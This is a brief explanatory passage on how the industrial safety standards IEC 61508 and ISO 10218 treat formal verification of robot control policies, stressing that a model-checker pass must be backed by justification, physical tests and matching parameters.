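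IEC 61508, the general safety standard that defines the four safety integrity levels, lists formal methods and formal proof among its techniques for safety software and recommends them most strongly at the highest level. It also calls for developers to justify relying on any verification tool, such as a model checker, whose errors could leave a fault unnoticed. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for safety functions such as the emergency stop, which a robot needs even if its policy has passed a check.

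A formal check can count as evidence, but a pass alone does not show that a robot meets the rules. The manufacturer also has to justify the safety property and search depth, support the model with tests on the physical robot, and show that the robot runs exactly the parameters that passed.
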